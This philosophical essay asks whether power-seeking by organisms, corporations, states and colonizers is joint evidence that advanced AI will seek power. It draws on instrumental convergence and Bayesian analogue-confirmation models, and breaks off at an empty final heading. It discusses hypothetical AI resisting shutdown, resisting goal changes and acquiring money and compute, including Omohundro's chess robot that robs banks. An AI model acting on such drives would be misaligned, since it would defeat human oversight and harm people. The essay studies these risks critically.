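# Do corporations, states, colonizers and evolved organisms give joint evidence that advanced AI will seek power?

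## The claim, the four sources and what counts as seeking power

Some researchers expect advanced AI systems to seek power by gathering money, computing capacity and influence, and by resisting shutdown, even when their makers gave them goals that have nothing to do with power. "Advanced" here has roughly the meaning given by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Such a system beats the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as science or military strategy. It also makes and carries out plans, and understands what control over people and things would let it do. The case for the prediction rests partly on theory and partly on comparison with agents that people have watched for much longer: living organisms, corporations, states and colonizers.

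Male chimpanzees patrol the edges of their group's range, sometimes kill members of neighbouring groups, and in some cases take over their land. In the 1870s John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil bought up or drove out most rival refiners in the United States, until it controlled about nine-tenths of the country's refining. Rome had beaten Carthage in two wars before it besieged the city in a third and destroyed it in 146 BC. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with a few hundred Spanish soldiers, allied with the Aztecs' enemies and took the Aztec capital two years later. Spain then ruled the country for three centuries.

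The categories overlap. Spain was a state as well as a colonizer, and the English East India Company was a corporation that came to govern much of India. Colonizers are still worth treating separately because they often met people far weaker than themselves. Andrew Bard Schmookler observes in *The Parable of the Tribes* that conquest transforms the conquered society most where the gap in power is widest, and people worry about AI because it could open a wide gap between itself and humans.

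Call it power-seeking when an agent acquires or keeps control over resources, or over other agents, beyond what the task in hand requires. The argument from the four cases to AI then runs:

1. Organisms, corporations, states and colonizers often seek power.
2. They differ greatly in what they consist of, how they arose and what they are after.
3. The best explanation for the same behaviour in such different agents is something they share: each pursues goals, and control over resources and rivals helps with almost any goal.
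4. Advanced AI systems will pursue goals too, and control will help them as well.
5. No difference between AI and the four removes the tendency.
6. So advanced AI systems will probably seek power, unless something restrains them.

Nobody seems to have published the whole argument. Different writers have made parts of it, and the closest thing to a combined version is an exchange of comments under Carlsmith's online post, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. Koen wrote that a whole body of work shows that evolved systems are often power-seeking. When Carlsmith asked for examples, Koen pointed mainly to the literature on kings and empires, and also to bacteria and plants that spread until they have used up whatever is available. But Koen was arguing for optimism, because engineers design AI systems, and listed designs meant to avoid or cap power-seeking. Another commenter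 there made a point close to premise 3, comparing power-seeking with convergent evolution, in which unrelated lineages develop similar traits because they face similar problems.

A more modest version of the conclusion is that the four comparisons together support the prediction better than any one of them does. How much better depends largely on whether all four could be misleading for the same reason.

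### Instrumental convergence

Premises 3 and 4 rely on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals (goals they have for their own sake) have reason to pursue the same means, such as survival and resources. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for this claim in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), where he described a set of "drives" that would appear in sufficiently advanced AI of any design unless someone explicitly counteracted them.

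*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives the example of a chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. The goal doesn't include survival or wealth, but it gives the robot reason to seek both. The robot wins no more games once someone unplugs it, so any plan that prevents this scores higher than one that allows it. Money buys chess books and tutors, and extra computing power improves play, so the robot has reason to acquire both, if necessary by robbing banks and breaking into other people's computers. It would also resist an engineer who tried to make it value checkers, because it would then play less chess.

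The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argues that certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources.

Bostrom credits Omohundro with the underlying idea but dislikes the word "drive". People file tax returns because not filing brings trouble that would get in the way of nearly everything else they want, and nobody would say they have a drive to do it. The distinction matters for the comparison with organisms, which do have drives. An evolved drive is a motive that natural selection built in and that an agent has for its own sake. The fear of death is an obvious candidate. An AI system might have no evolved drives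 and still have a reason to stay in operation, because being shut down would get in the way of its other goals. If chimpanzees take land only because of evolved drives, their behaviour is poor evidence that clever agents with other goals would also take land as a means to those goals.

Bostrom qualified the thesis by noting that expansion may not be worthwhile for agents that can't easily acquire resources, or whose rivals are about as strong as they are. Later work has been more critical. J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses decision theory to examine what rational agents would tend to choose if their desires were picked at random. Gallow found a bias towards preserving one's own desires, as Bostrom had conjectured, and another towards choices that leave less to chance. Both fall well short of a tendency to seize resources, and Gallow thinks nobody can show that agents would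 seek power in a worrying sense without assuming more about what they are like and what they want. One reason to study real agents is that their record might help to supply these assumptions, provided that AI resembles those agents in the right way.

### Power, and how much of it

Carlsmith worries about systems that gain and keep power in ways nobody intended, because of problems with their objectives. That description suits a product, whose designers have intentions, but it doesn't apply to a chimpanzee and fits an empire poorly. The definition used here therefore measures power-seeking against the task at hand.

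A more formal definition comes from the machine-learning researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues, and the philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines it closely. In simplified form, the power an agent has in a situation *s* is

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

Here V\*(*s*) is the total reward the agent could collect from *s* onwards if it acted as well as possible. R(*s*) is the reward it gets for being in *s*, which the formula subtracts so that only future rewards count. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. E is an average over the goals the agent might have, so power here means being well placed to achieve whichever of those goals the agent turns out to have.

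Thorstad objects that seeking power in this sense is compatible with wanting to benefit humanity, save the whales or drink green tea. It need not leave anyone worse off. Standard Oil alarmed people because of its control over other people's livelihoods, and a definition that covers the four sources has to include control of that kind.

Measuring against the task is hard when the task has no natural stopping point. If a firm's directors want the highest possible return, no sum of money is strictly more than the job requires. Even a small, finite task may not help. Bostrom imagines an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could spend more resources checking that there really are 32, and keep checking forever if using the resources carried no penalty and it had nothing better to do. A workable baseline is what comparable agents manage with. For example, a refinery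 can refine oil without owning its competitors. This baseline is only a rough guide for organisms, because nobody has assigned them a task. The closest equivalent is the need the organism is meeting at the time.

The definition concerns behaviour, so it covers both agents that plan to gain control and agents that merely act in ways that have that result. Bacteria can therefore count as seeking power, but that doesn't settle whether they are good evidence about a machine that plans.

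### Three claims that are easy to run together

Thorstad separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often merge:

- *Goal Realization*: there are things, such as power, that would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

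Bostrom moves from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit with the single word "implying". Thorstad thinks this step needs an argument, because agents have more than one goal. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. The step to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit needs a further argument about degree, because someone who wants a monthly salary is already pursuing money, and that is far less than wanting control of everyone.

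Evidence for one of these claims is therefore not yet evidence for the next. The history of corporations and states is mostly a record of how they behaved, so it bears on Goal Pursuit. It provides much less evidence for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, because no firm or empire has disempowered humanity, and the closest cases are colonizers who subdued particular peoples. The ordinary cases still have some relevance to the catastrophic claim. An agent that never sought power would never seek it to excess, so evidence of moderate power-seeking rules out one way the catastrophic claim could be false. But it barely changes how far we should expect AI systems to go.

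### When a difference from AI matters

An argument by analogy uses something already observed, the source, to draw a conclusion about something else, the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the form: the source resembles the target in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the target has that feature too, or one like it. *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* (Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich, 2019) reports a consensus among philosophers that such an argument can make a hypothesis plausible enough to investigate but cannot confirm it.

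The strength of an analogy depends on how each similarity or difference bears on the trait in question, so counting similarities and subtracting differences is not a good way to judge it. The encyclopedia gives an example. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Present-day Mars resembles Antarctica more closely than ancient Mars did, because it is colder. But cold hinders life, so the argument is weaker for present-day Mars than for ancient Mars.

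The philosopher Paul Bartha turned this into two requirements, which the encyclopedia also describes. First, there must be a clear connection, within the source, between the known similarities and the trait that the argument carries over. Second, there must be no critical disanalogy, meaning no difference that breaks this connection in the target. For power-seeking, a disanalogy matters only if it could explain the power-seeking in the source. It is irrelevant that chimpanzees have fur and AI systems do not, but chimpanzees' evolved drives for territory and rank are a serious objection, because those drives might be the whole reason they take land.

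Carlsmith applies much the same test to a related comparison. Some writers argue that the fate of chimpanzees now lies in human hands because humans are more intelligent, and that humans should take this as a warning about building machines more intelligent than themselves. Carlsmith finds the argument suggestive but points out that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will control many aspects of how AI systems come about. This difference passes the test, since the lack of any steering could well explain how the chimpanzees lost out. (Carlsmith adds that the control people have may still prove inadequate.)

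Differences between AI and the four sources can also be reasons to expect more power-seeking from AI. Carlsmith notes that human abilities limit what corporations can do, and human values guide them, in ways that would not hold for a corporation with no humans in it. If those values are what keeps most firms within bounds, the corporate record understates the danger from AI.

With four sources, it also matters how many of them differ from AI in the same way. A shared disanalogy is a feature that all four sources have, that AI may lack, and that could explain their power-seeking. Evolved human motives are the leading candidate, since people run corporations, states and colonies and are themselves evolved organisms. An idiosyncratic disanalogy is such a feature found in only one source, such as a corporation's legal duties to its shareholders. Those duties can undermine the comparison between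 corporations and AI without affecting the other three comparisons.

### Four questions for each source

Four questions help to sort the evidence, and each applies to every source.

1. How common is power-seeking once one counts the quiet cases? Rome and Standard Oil are famous because they grew. Firms that stayed small and states that kept to their borders leave less of a mark on the record, and many that did not grow have vanished from it. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because some cases were more likely than others to survive or be noticed. There are quiet cases in biology too. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims about until it finds a suitable rock, fixes itself there for good, and then digests part of its own brain.

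2. What causes it? The same conquest might come from a plan in which land is a means to something else, from an evolved taste for dominance, or from a contest in which the unambitious did not last. Only the first of these is instrumental convergence, and each gives a different reason for thinking that AI would or would not behave in the same way.

3. What restrains it? Omohundro remarks that laws and their enforcement usually keep human sociopaths from doing harm, and he wanted similar structures for machines, alongside cooperative goals. Bostrom's point about rivals of equal strength belongs here as well. An agent that behaves well only because its neighbours could punish it is weak evidence about how an AI system would behave if nobody could.

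4. What is peculiar to this source? A corporation can own other corporations outright, while a chimpanzee cannot own another chimpanzee. An organism reproduces, and a state usually does not. Most such peculiarities will turn out to be like the fur, and the work lies in finding the few that could account for the power-seeking by themselves.

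## How agreement among flawed analogies can count as evidence

The comparisons of AI with organisms, corporations, states and colonizers are all flawed, and the value of their agreement depends on whether they share the same flaw. Similarly, four witnesses with bad eyesight who separately pick the same man out of a line-up can make a strong case against him, but not if all four had seen his photograph in that morning's paper. Supporting a conclusion with several lines of evidence whose faults differ is called triangulation. We can use probability theory to estimate roughly how much support this provides, and the most useful model comes from the physics of black holes.

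### Black holes and draining water

Stephen Hawking calculated in the 1970s that black holes should give off faint heat radiation. Nobody can observe it, because it is far weaker than the background radiation that fills space. In 1981 William Unruh proposed looking for a similar effect with sound. Crowther and colleagues describe the simplest set-up, in which water runs down a drain faster than sound travels through it. Sound from a speaker below the drain cannot escape upwards, just as light cannot escape from a black hole. Physicists call such systems dumb holes, using "dumb" to mean mute. In 2016 Jeff Steinhauer reported observing the sound version of Hawking's radiation in an ultracold gas.

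*Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues, 2019) argues that results like this can be evidence about real black holes. It uses a Bayesian model, which treats degrees of belief as probabilities and updates them on new evidence.

In this model, the fluid experiment is evidence about black holes only if some general statement, X, bears on both systems. The equations for the two have the same form but rest on different assumptions, and someone who sees no connection between those assumptions should be exactly as unsure about black holes after the experiment as before. Here X is that physics at the very smallest scales makes no significant difference to the radiation. Hawking's calculation relies on wavelengths so short that the theory behind it probably fails there, and the fluid calculation has the same problem at the scale of molecules. Unruh and Ralf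 Schützhold gave theoretical reasons for thinking that the problem is harmless in both cases. If they are right, both calculations are more trustworthy. Seeing the effect in a fluid therefore makes X more probable, which in turn makes radiation from black holes more probable.

The inference works only if X is uncertain at the start, and if both the source's behaviour and the claim about the target are more likely when X is true than when it is false. The model also assumes that X is the only connection between the systems, so once someone knows whether X is true, learning about one source gives them no further information about another source or the target.

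Let *x* be the starting probability of X, and let *m*₁ and *m*₀ be the probability of the target claim if X is true and if X is false. Each agreeing source has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable its behaviour is if X is true than if X is false. Multiplying the ratios of all the sources together gives γ. The probability of the target claim then rises by

Δ = *x*(1 − *x*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀)(γ − 1) / (*x*γ + 1 − *x*)

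Every new source increases γ and therefore Δ. If X starts out improbable, each of the first few sources may add more than the one before, but eventually each adds less. As γ grows without limit, Δ approaches (1 − *x*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀). Adding that to the target claim's starting probability, *x m*₁ + (1 − *x*)*m*₀, gives *m*₁. More sources can at most make X certain, so they can't remove any doubt about the target claim that would remain even then. For the values that Dardashti and colleagues plotted, with X more likely than not at the start, the gains levelled off after about three or four successful experiments.

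They also proved that, under their assumptions, we learn less from a source when people were already confident about how it would behave. Physicists understand ultracold gases of Steinhauer's kind better than superfluid helium-3, so finding the effect in helium would be more informative. By the same logic, we learn less from a power-hungry empire than from a power-hungry agent of a kind that nobody expected to want power.

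### The four sources in numbers

Let X be the statement that goal pursuit itself produces power-seeking in any kind of agent. The target claim is that advanced AI will seek power. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

Suppose X has a prior probability of 0.5, and that if X is true, every source shows power-seeking. If X is false, each source still has a 0.3 chance of showing it through a fault of its own, meaning a peculiarity that leads to power-seeking independently of goal pursuit as such.

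All four sources turn out to show power-seeking. If X is true, the probability of this was 1. If X is false, four separate faults had to coincide, and the probability was 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0081. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1/0.0081, or about 123. By Bayes's theorem, we multiply the prior odds on X by this ratio, so even odds become 123 to 1, a probability of 0.99. Each comparison is rather weak alone, since a single source would have given a ratio of 3.33 and a probability of 0.77.

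Now add a 0.3 chance, independent of X, that the four sources have a flaw in common which makes all of them seek power anyway. Suppose too that AI lacks the feature responsible. (If AI had it as well, the comparison would hold after all, though for a different reason.) When X is false, there are now two ways for all four to show power-seeking. Either the shared flaw is present, with probability 0.3, or it is absent and the four separate faults coincide:

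0.3 + 0.7 × 0.0081 = 0.3057

The likelihood ratio falls from 123 to 1/0.3057 = 3.27, and the probability of X falls from 0.99 to 0.77. Further sources hardly help. Each one makes the second term smaller, but the 0.3 remains, so even an endless supply could raise the ratio only to 1/0.3 = 3.33. That is what one source was worth when there was no shared flaw. (The match is exact only because both chances happen to be 0.3.)

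The last step is to work out what X implies for AI. Suppose the probability that advanced AI seeks power is 0.8 if X is true and 0.3 if X is false. The first figure is below 1 because designers might succeed in limiting their systems' goals, and the second is above 0 because AI might seek power in some other way, for instance by imitating people. Before any evidence, the probability is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55. Four agreeing sources with no shared flaw raise it to 0.992 × 0.8 + 0.008 × 0.3 = 0.80. If the sources might share a flaw, they raise it to 0.766 × 0.8 + 0.234 × 0.3 = 0.68.

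| Agreeing sources | Likelihood ratio, no shared flaw | Probability that AI seeks power | Likelihood ratio, possible shared flaw | Probability that AI seeks power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 3.33 | 0.68 | 1.96 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 11.1 | 0.76 | 2.75 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 37.0 | 0.79 | 3.14 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 123 | 0.80 | 3.27 | 0.68 |
| Endless | No limit | 0.80 | 3.33 | 0.68 |

Even without a shared flaw, the third and fourth sources together multiply the likelihood ratio by eleven but add only about four percentage points to the probability for AI, because by then the limit is the 0.8. A fifth analogy would make almost no difference, so getting past that limit requires learning more about AI.

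### When separate faults do no harm

In the first version of the example, each source had a three-in-ten chance of an idiosyncratic fault, but these faults barely mattered. They were independent, so finding one in corporations would have given no reason to expect one in states, and it was unlikely that every source had one.

Agreement can be weak evidence even when the sources share no flaw, if each is likely to have a fault of its own. Suppose there is no shared flaw and each source's chance of a fault rises from 0.3 to 0.9, with everything else unchanged. The probability that all four have faults is then 0.66, the likelihood ratio is only 1.5, and the probability of X ends up at 0.60. A critic can therefore weaken the argument by showing, for each source separately, that something peculiar to it would probably have produced the power-seeking anyway.

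Even an unlikely flaw shared by the four sources can greatly weaken their evidence, because the sources would then not be independent. The ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the probability of the shared flaw. If that probability is 0.1, the four sources give a ratio of about 9. Even at 0.01, they give about 55, less than half of the original 123. Anyone who thinks their agreement is overwhelming evidence therefore has to be nearly certain that they share no flaw.

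A flaw might also affect only some of the sources. Suppose the 0.3 chance is of a flaw shared by three sources, and the fourth can fail only independently of them. The ratio is then 10.5, and the probability of X is 0.91. The three together contribute a ratio of 3.14, while the fourth alone contributes 3.33. This is a good reason to look hard for a source that lacks what the others have in common.

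How people chose the sources also matters. Someone who set out to collect power-hungry agents would have found four of them whether or not X was true. This selection effect works just like a shared flaw, and the remedy is to count agents that don't seek power as well. The earlier ratios also rest on the generous assumption that every source must show power-seeking if X is true. If each does so with probability 0.8, the ratio drops from 123 to about 51, or from 3.27 to 1.9 with the possible shared flaw.

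A more basic worry is whether the model applies here at all, because everyone in the debate already knew the relevant facts, such as Rome's destruction of Carthage. According to Bartha, an argument by analogy can't confirm anything in the Bayesian sense, because the facts it relies on are part of the background knowledge and can't raise a probability that already takes them into account. Dardashti and colleagues reply that laboratory analogues avoid this problem because they produce new evidence. The four sources mostly provide facts that were already known.

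One way around this is to treat the starting 0.5 as the probability that someone would give X if they did not know the record. This is awkward to imagine, since few people who understand what a goal is have never heard of a war. The likelihood ratio is easier to defend because it compares how well X and its rivals explain what happened, and that comparison makes sense for old facts as well as new ones. But the final figures should not be taken as anyone's actual degree of belief.

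### Whether the inference is circular

Crowther and colleagues reject the whole approach because they think the model assumes what it sets out to show. They distinguish the claim that anything current theory describes accurately will radiate from the claim that actual black holes radiate. Experiments on fluids can support the first, they argue, but the second also requires that the theory fits black holes, which no experiment on a fluid can establish. In the Bayesian version, anyone who links X to the target makes this assumption. They find it absurd that physicists could grow ever more confident about black holes through laboratory work alone, without observing one.

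The corresponding claims for AI would be that any agent that pursues goals in the relevant way seeks power, and that advanced AI systems pursue goals in that way. The record of corporations and states is relevant to the first claim, but the second is a separate question.

They add an example from the philosophy of mind. A functionalist gives a probability of, say, 0.75 to the claim that any system with a certain functional organisation is conscious. A dualist gives it 0.01. Both then observe thousands of conscious humans. If each observation raises the probability a little, both should eventually conclude that the population of China, taken as one system with the right organisation, is conscious too. The dualist objects that observing humans cannot show whether such a system is conscious.

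The objection is fair, but the model can accommodate it. Dualists expect humans to be conscious whether or not functionalism is true, so for them each observation has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the probability of functionalism. On their view, the thousands of humans share a flaw as analogies because they all have something, perhaps a soul, that the population of China may lack. The example shows why many cases of one kind shouldn't be counted as independent sources, but it doesn't show that sources of different kinds can't provide evidence about a target.

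Evans and Thébault (2020), in *On the Limits of Experimental Knowledge*, answer the charge of circularity. If the objection is that the target claim must start with a probability above zero, it applies to all inductive reasoning. Someone who has seen a white raven gives the claim that all ravens are black a probability of zero, and no number of black ravens will change that. They think the objection is better read as one about rule circularity, which means using a type of inference to defend itself. Such a defense would fail against someone who rejects all induction, but not necessarily against someone who accepts other kinds of induction, because those can help to justify the disputed kind. They call this inductive triangulation.

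Their main example is the interior of stars. No light from the nuclear reactions in a star's core reaches an observer directly, but physicists built a well-supported theory of those reactions from several kinds of evidence. They compared the light of stars and interstellar gas with the spectra of elements in the laboratory, and they combined the brightness and temperature of stars with reaction rates from particle accelerators. Neutrinos, which do escape from the core, later gave more direct evidence. The first neutrino measurements disagreed with the theory, and physicists resolved the discrepancy only when they established that neutrinos change type. Evans and Thébault think this case differs from the dumb holes only in degree.

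Their reply seems right about circularity, since assuming that X has some bearing on the target is not the same as assuming the conclusion. But part of the objection still holds, because no fact about empires or chimpanzees could have supplied the 0.8 and the 0.3 in the example. Someone who doubts that AI systems pursue goals in the relevant way might put both figures at 0.3. For that person, the four sources leave the probability at 0.3, however well they agree. Only evidence about AI would change their mind, and that is much easier to get than evidence about black hole radiation, because researchers can run AI systems and test them.

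Evans and Thébault concede that if someone gives the universality arguments (the case for X) a low enough credence, no number of analogue experiments can make the conclusion well supported. This follows if a shared flaw is possible, but not from the model of Dardashti and colleagues on its own, where enough independent sources will overcome any starting probability above zero. In the example, the ratio could never pass 3.33, so a person who started with a probability of 0.05 for X could never get beyond 0.15, no matter how many sources agreed.

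### When varied evidence confirms less

Four different kinds of agent seem to give better evidence than four empires would. Philosophers call the general idea the variety-of-evidence thesis: other things being equal, more varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly. The thesis is not universally true. *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments* (Hartmann and Bovens, 2001) shows that, under some conditions, several positive results from one doubtful instrument confirm a hypothesis more than the same number from independent instruments.

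In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann model an instrument as either perfectly reliable, with probability *r*, or a randomizer that gives a positive report with probability *a* whatever the truth is. When two positive reports concern the same consequence of the hypothesis, getting them from two instruments supports the hypothesis more than getting both from one only if 2(1 − *a*)(1 − *r*) < 1.

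Suppose that *r* = 0.2 and *a* = 0.2 and, for simplicity, that the instruments test the hypothesis directly. Two positive reports from one instrument have a probability of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.232 if the hypothesis is true and 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.032 if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 7.25. With two separate instruments, each report has a ratio of 0.36/0.16 = 2.25, which gives 5.06 for the pair. From a starting probability of 0.5, the single instrument raises the probability of the hypothesis to 0.88 and the pair raises it to 0.84. The single instrument does better because a randomizer rarely gives a positive report at these settings, so two in a row are stronger evidence that an instrument is working properly than one report would be.

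This result depends on treating a faulty instrument as a randomizer, which gives a fresh random answer each time. Claveau (2013), in *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis*, replaced the randomizer with a biased instrument that always errs in the same direction. With the same numbers, a second report from a single instrument then adds nothing. The ratio stays at 2.25 and the probability of the hypothesis at 0.69, while two independent instruments still raise it to 0.84. Bias fits the four sources better, because if an evolved taste for dominance makes one empire seek power regardless of its goals, it will presumably do the same to the next.

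Claveau and Grenier's *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* keeps the systematic bias and distinguishes two ways evidence can vary. The instruments may differ, or they may test different consequences of the hypothesis. Completely independent instruments always confirm the hypothesis more than a completely shared one, but testing different consequences can still confirm it less than testing the same consequence twice.

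In one example, the hypothesis starts with a probability of 0.5, and the instrument has a 0.75 chance of being reliable. The consequence being tested holds a third of the time if the hypothesis is true and one time in a hundred if it is false. One positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis to 0.79. A second report on the same consequence leaves it unchanged, but a positive report from the same instrument on a different consequence lowers it to 0.67. Two unlikely consequences would both have to be true for a reliable instrument to give those reports, whereas an instrument with a positive bias would give them whether or not the consequences were true. The probability of such a bias rises from 0.08 to 0.39 after one report and to 0.67 after two.

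In the case of power-seeking, the "instrument" in this example could be a single writer who supplies all the cases. If X makes power-seeking only moderately likely in any given kind of agent, a reader who hears from one writer that apes, companies, empires and settlers all seek power may reasonably begin to doubt the writer, and the fourth case may then weaken the argument. This cannot happen in the worked example above, where X makes power-seeking certain in every source. The danger is smaller when a different group of specialists, with no stake in the AI debate, has documented each kind of agent.

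Real sources are seldom completely independent or completely alike, and the results for these intermediate cases are messier. Claveau and Grenier found that a partial increase in the instruments' independence can lower confirmation, even when the instruments are probably reliable, although moving from shared to fully independent instruments always raises it. Making the consequences slightly more varied failed to help in roughly 28 per cent of the combinations of values they examined. The failure rate in practice could differ, because nobody knows how common each combination is. Claveau and Grenier advise keeping the variety-of-evidence thesis as a rule of thumb with exceptions. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*, by Osimani and Landes, later allowed for both systematic bias and the random errors that even good instruments make. The thesis also failed in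 their model, but over a considerably smaller range of cases.

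## The view that one common cause runs through all four sources

In the worked example, X was the statement that goal pursuit itself produces power-seeking in any kind of agent. X offers a simple explanation for why the four sources agree. Whatever an agent wants, it will usually get more of it if it has money, territory, allies and time. Carlsmith thinks power is useful for achieving objectives almost by definition. But an agent may fail to notice that power would help, or may want other things more. So anyone arguing for X also has to show that very different agents seek power because it is useful.

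### Unlike goals, similar steps

The Jacobins wanted a republic of virtue, the Bolsheviks a workers' state, and the Iranian revolutionaries of 1979 an Islamic one. All three purged their rivals, brought armed force under their own control and silenced hostile newspapers. They had good reason to do so despite their different goals, because a government that plans to redistribute land or impose religious law must first stop the old regime's army from returning it to power.

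Religious bodies have made similar moves without a revolution. In the eleventh and twelfth centuries, popes and emperors fought over who appointed bishops, because bishops controlled land and courts. The Jesuits, whose purpose was to spread and defend Catholic doctrine, ran schools for the elite and supplied kings with confessors. Regulators ask for bigger budgets and wider powers of inspection, which make almost any regulatory job easier. Even a tumour, which has no ambitions, gains resources by prompting the body to grow new blood vessels that feed it, and protects itself by evading the immune system.

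The argument from such precedents is that a single explanation for all four cases is better than a separate one for each. If revolutionaries, priests, officials and cancer cells all take control of supplies and disable whatever could stop them, the usefulness of those steps explains every case.

As evidence, though, the list suffers from the selection effect described earlier, because it includes only cases of power-seeking. Someone looking for the opposite could have found the Amish, who have mostly stayed out of public office, or the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which closed a few years after its chairman, Alfred Kahn, campaigned in the 1970s to deregulate the airlines it controlled.

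Some of the usual examples are also weaker than they first appear. The US Department of Homeland Security has handled immigration and disaster relief as well as counterterrorism from the start, because Congress created it by merging 22 existing agencies, so it isn't a case of a counterterrorism office taking on new duties. And the list is less varied than it seems, because revolutionary movements, churches and government departments all consist of people and could share a flaw. The tumour doesn't consist of people, but it doesn't pursue goals either. It has a blood supply because cells that happened to attract one left more descendants.

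The precedents are most useful for showing how particular obstacles can lead those pursuing a goal to seek power. To use such precedents as evidence, a researcher would have to choose cases without knowing how they ended, for example by taking every religious order founded in a given century and counting how many sought influence over rulers.

### When power is cheap

Most people don't seem very interested in power, which looks like a problem for this view. Carlsmith cites two writers who make this point. Maciej Cegłowski gives the example of a brilliant but idle roommate. Steven Pinker writes that at least one advanced form of intelligence, women, evolved without the urge to conquer.

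Carlsmith replies that behaviour depends on an agent's capabilities and circumstances as well as its objectives. People live among others of roughly equal ability, under laws, with limited time, and with moral commitments that rule out many ways of getting ahead. Most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque, but for most of them, trying to found a billion-dollar company would be a poor use of their lives. They have a use for the money in both cases, and only the demands of founding a company deter them.

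A simple inequality expresses the idea. An agent has reason to seek some form of power when

(*q*₁ − *q*₀) × *V* > *C*

Here *q*₀ is the agent's chance of achieving its goal without the extra power, and *q*₁ is its chance with it. *V* is how much the goal matters to the agent, and *C* is what the agent must give up to get the power, in the same units. Suppose controlling a resource would raise the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.6. An agent that values its goal at 1,000 should give up as much as 100 for the resource, and one that values its goal at 10,000 should give up as much as 1,000. If control requires giving up 500, only the second agent seeks it, and an observer might attribute this to an ambitious character. If control requires giving up only 50, both agents seek it.

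The common-cause view therefore predicts that power-seeking will rise as power gets easier to gain. Firms should buy their rivals more often where the law allows it, states should press weak neighbours harder than strong ones, and colonizers should take most where they meet least resistance, as the conquests of Mexico and Peru suggest. Advanced AI might gain power unusually easily if it could copy itself or break into computers with little effort.

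The prediction would fail if agents regularly passed up useful power that had few drawbacks for them. Testing this requires a measure of drawbacks that doesn't depend on what the agent does. Thorstad looks like a counterexample, because he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. A defender of X can count Thorstad's conscience as a drawback, as Carlsmith's reply in effect does, but if defenders can add such drawbacks freely, they can explain away any refusal. The inequality then couldn't be used to predict what an AI system would do until someone had found out what it has in place of a conscience.

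An agent might also never consider seeking power. Carlsmith borrows the researcher Ben Garfinkel's example of people rarely considering plans that involve murder, perhaps because they were brought up not to. Training might likewise produce an AI system that plans well but never considers plans for gaining power. Carlsmith accepts this possibility and therefore treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim. He doubts that such a system would be easy to produce, because it would have to understand the world well enough to see that power would help, yet consistently ignore this.

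An agent that seeks more power when power is easier to get may still want it for its own sake, since someone with an evolved taste for dominance would do the same. A better test is whether the agent gives up power that has stopped being useful. An agent that wanted a province only for its silver should let it go once the mines are empty and the garrison costs more than the land brings in. If it holds on, it probably wants the province for some other reason. Real cases are rarely this clear, because an agent may keep power it has no present use for in case it needs it later.

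### States and corporations as artificial agents

The sources also differ in how closely they resemble AI, and on one view states and corporations resemble it more than any animal does. Runciman (2023), in *The Handover*, argues that modern states and corporations are artificial agents, built by people to serve human purposes and able to do things that no individual can. He takes the idea from Thomas Hobbes, whose *Leviathan* (1651) describes the state as an "artificial man". Runciman suggests that states, corporations and AI systems may have more in common with one another than with humans. His comparison is with humans, but if states are more like AI systems than humans are, they are presumably also more like AI systems than other animals are.

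Several of the similarities bear on power-seeking. A corporation or state starts with a purpose that someone else chose. Neither has a body that feels hunger or fear. Both carry on when their staff change, and a similar design can work in places as different as Denmark and South Korea. In the *Lewis-Runciman transcript* (2023), a conversation with the journalist Helen Lewis, Runciman adds that they live longer than people and can follow through on decisions in ways that take enormous organisation. If an agent like this resists being closed down, it can't be because it fears death.

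A corporation's managers may be afraid of losing their jobs, however. Runciman acknowledges that states and corporations have not entirely escaped their human origins, and Carlsmith counts them as human agents for much the same reason. Runciman spoke with Lewis just after OpenAI's board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. He saw the dismissal as a sign that an organisation's internal structure matters as much as the people in it, since a majority on a six-person board had been enough to remove Altman. But Altman was back within days, after nearly all the staff had threatened to leave, so in that case the people inside the corporation overrode its formal structure.

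Runciman's argument also covers fewer cases than it first appears to. He dates the modern state to the seventeenth century and the modern corporation to the eighteenth and nineteenth, and denies that ancient Rome was a robot in his sense. So the thesis may help explain Standard Oil, but not Rome's destruction of Carthage or Cortés's conquests. Runciman does not think that Hobbes's state has any intelligence of its own. It is strong because it acts on a large scale, whereas the AI systems that worry Carlsmith are dangerous largely because they plan.

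### What the theorem proves

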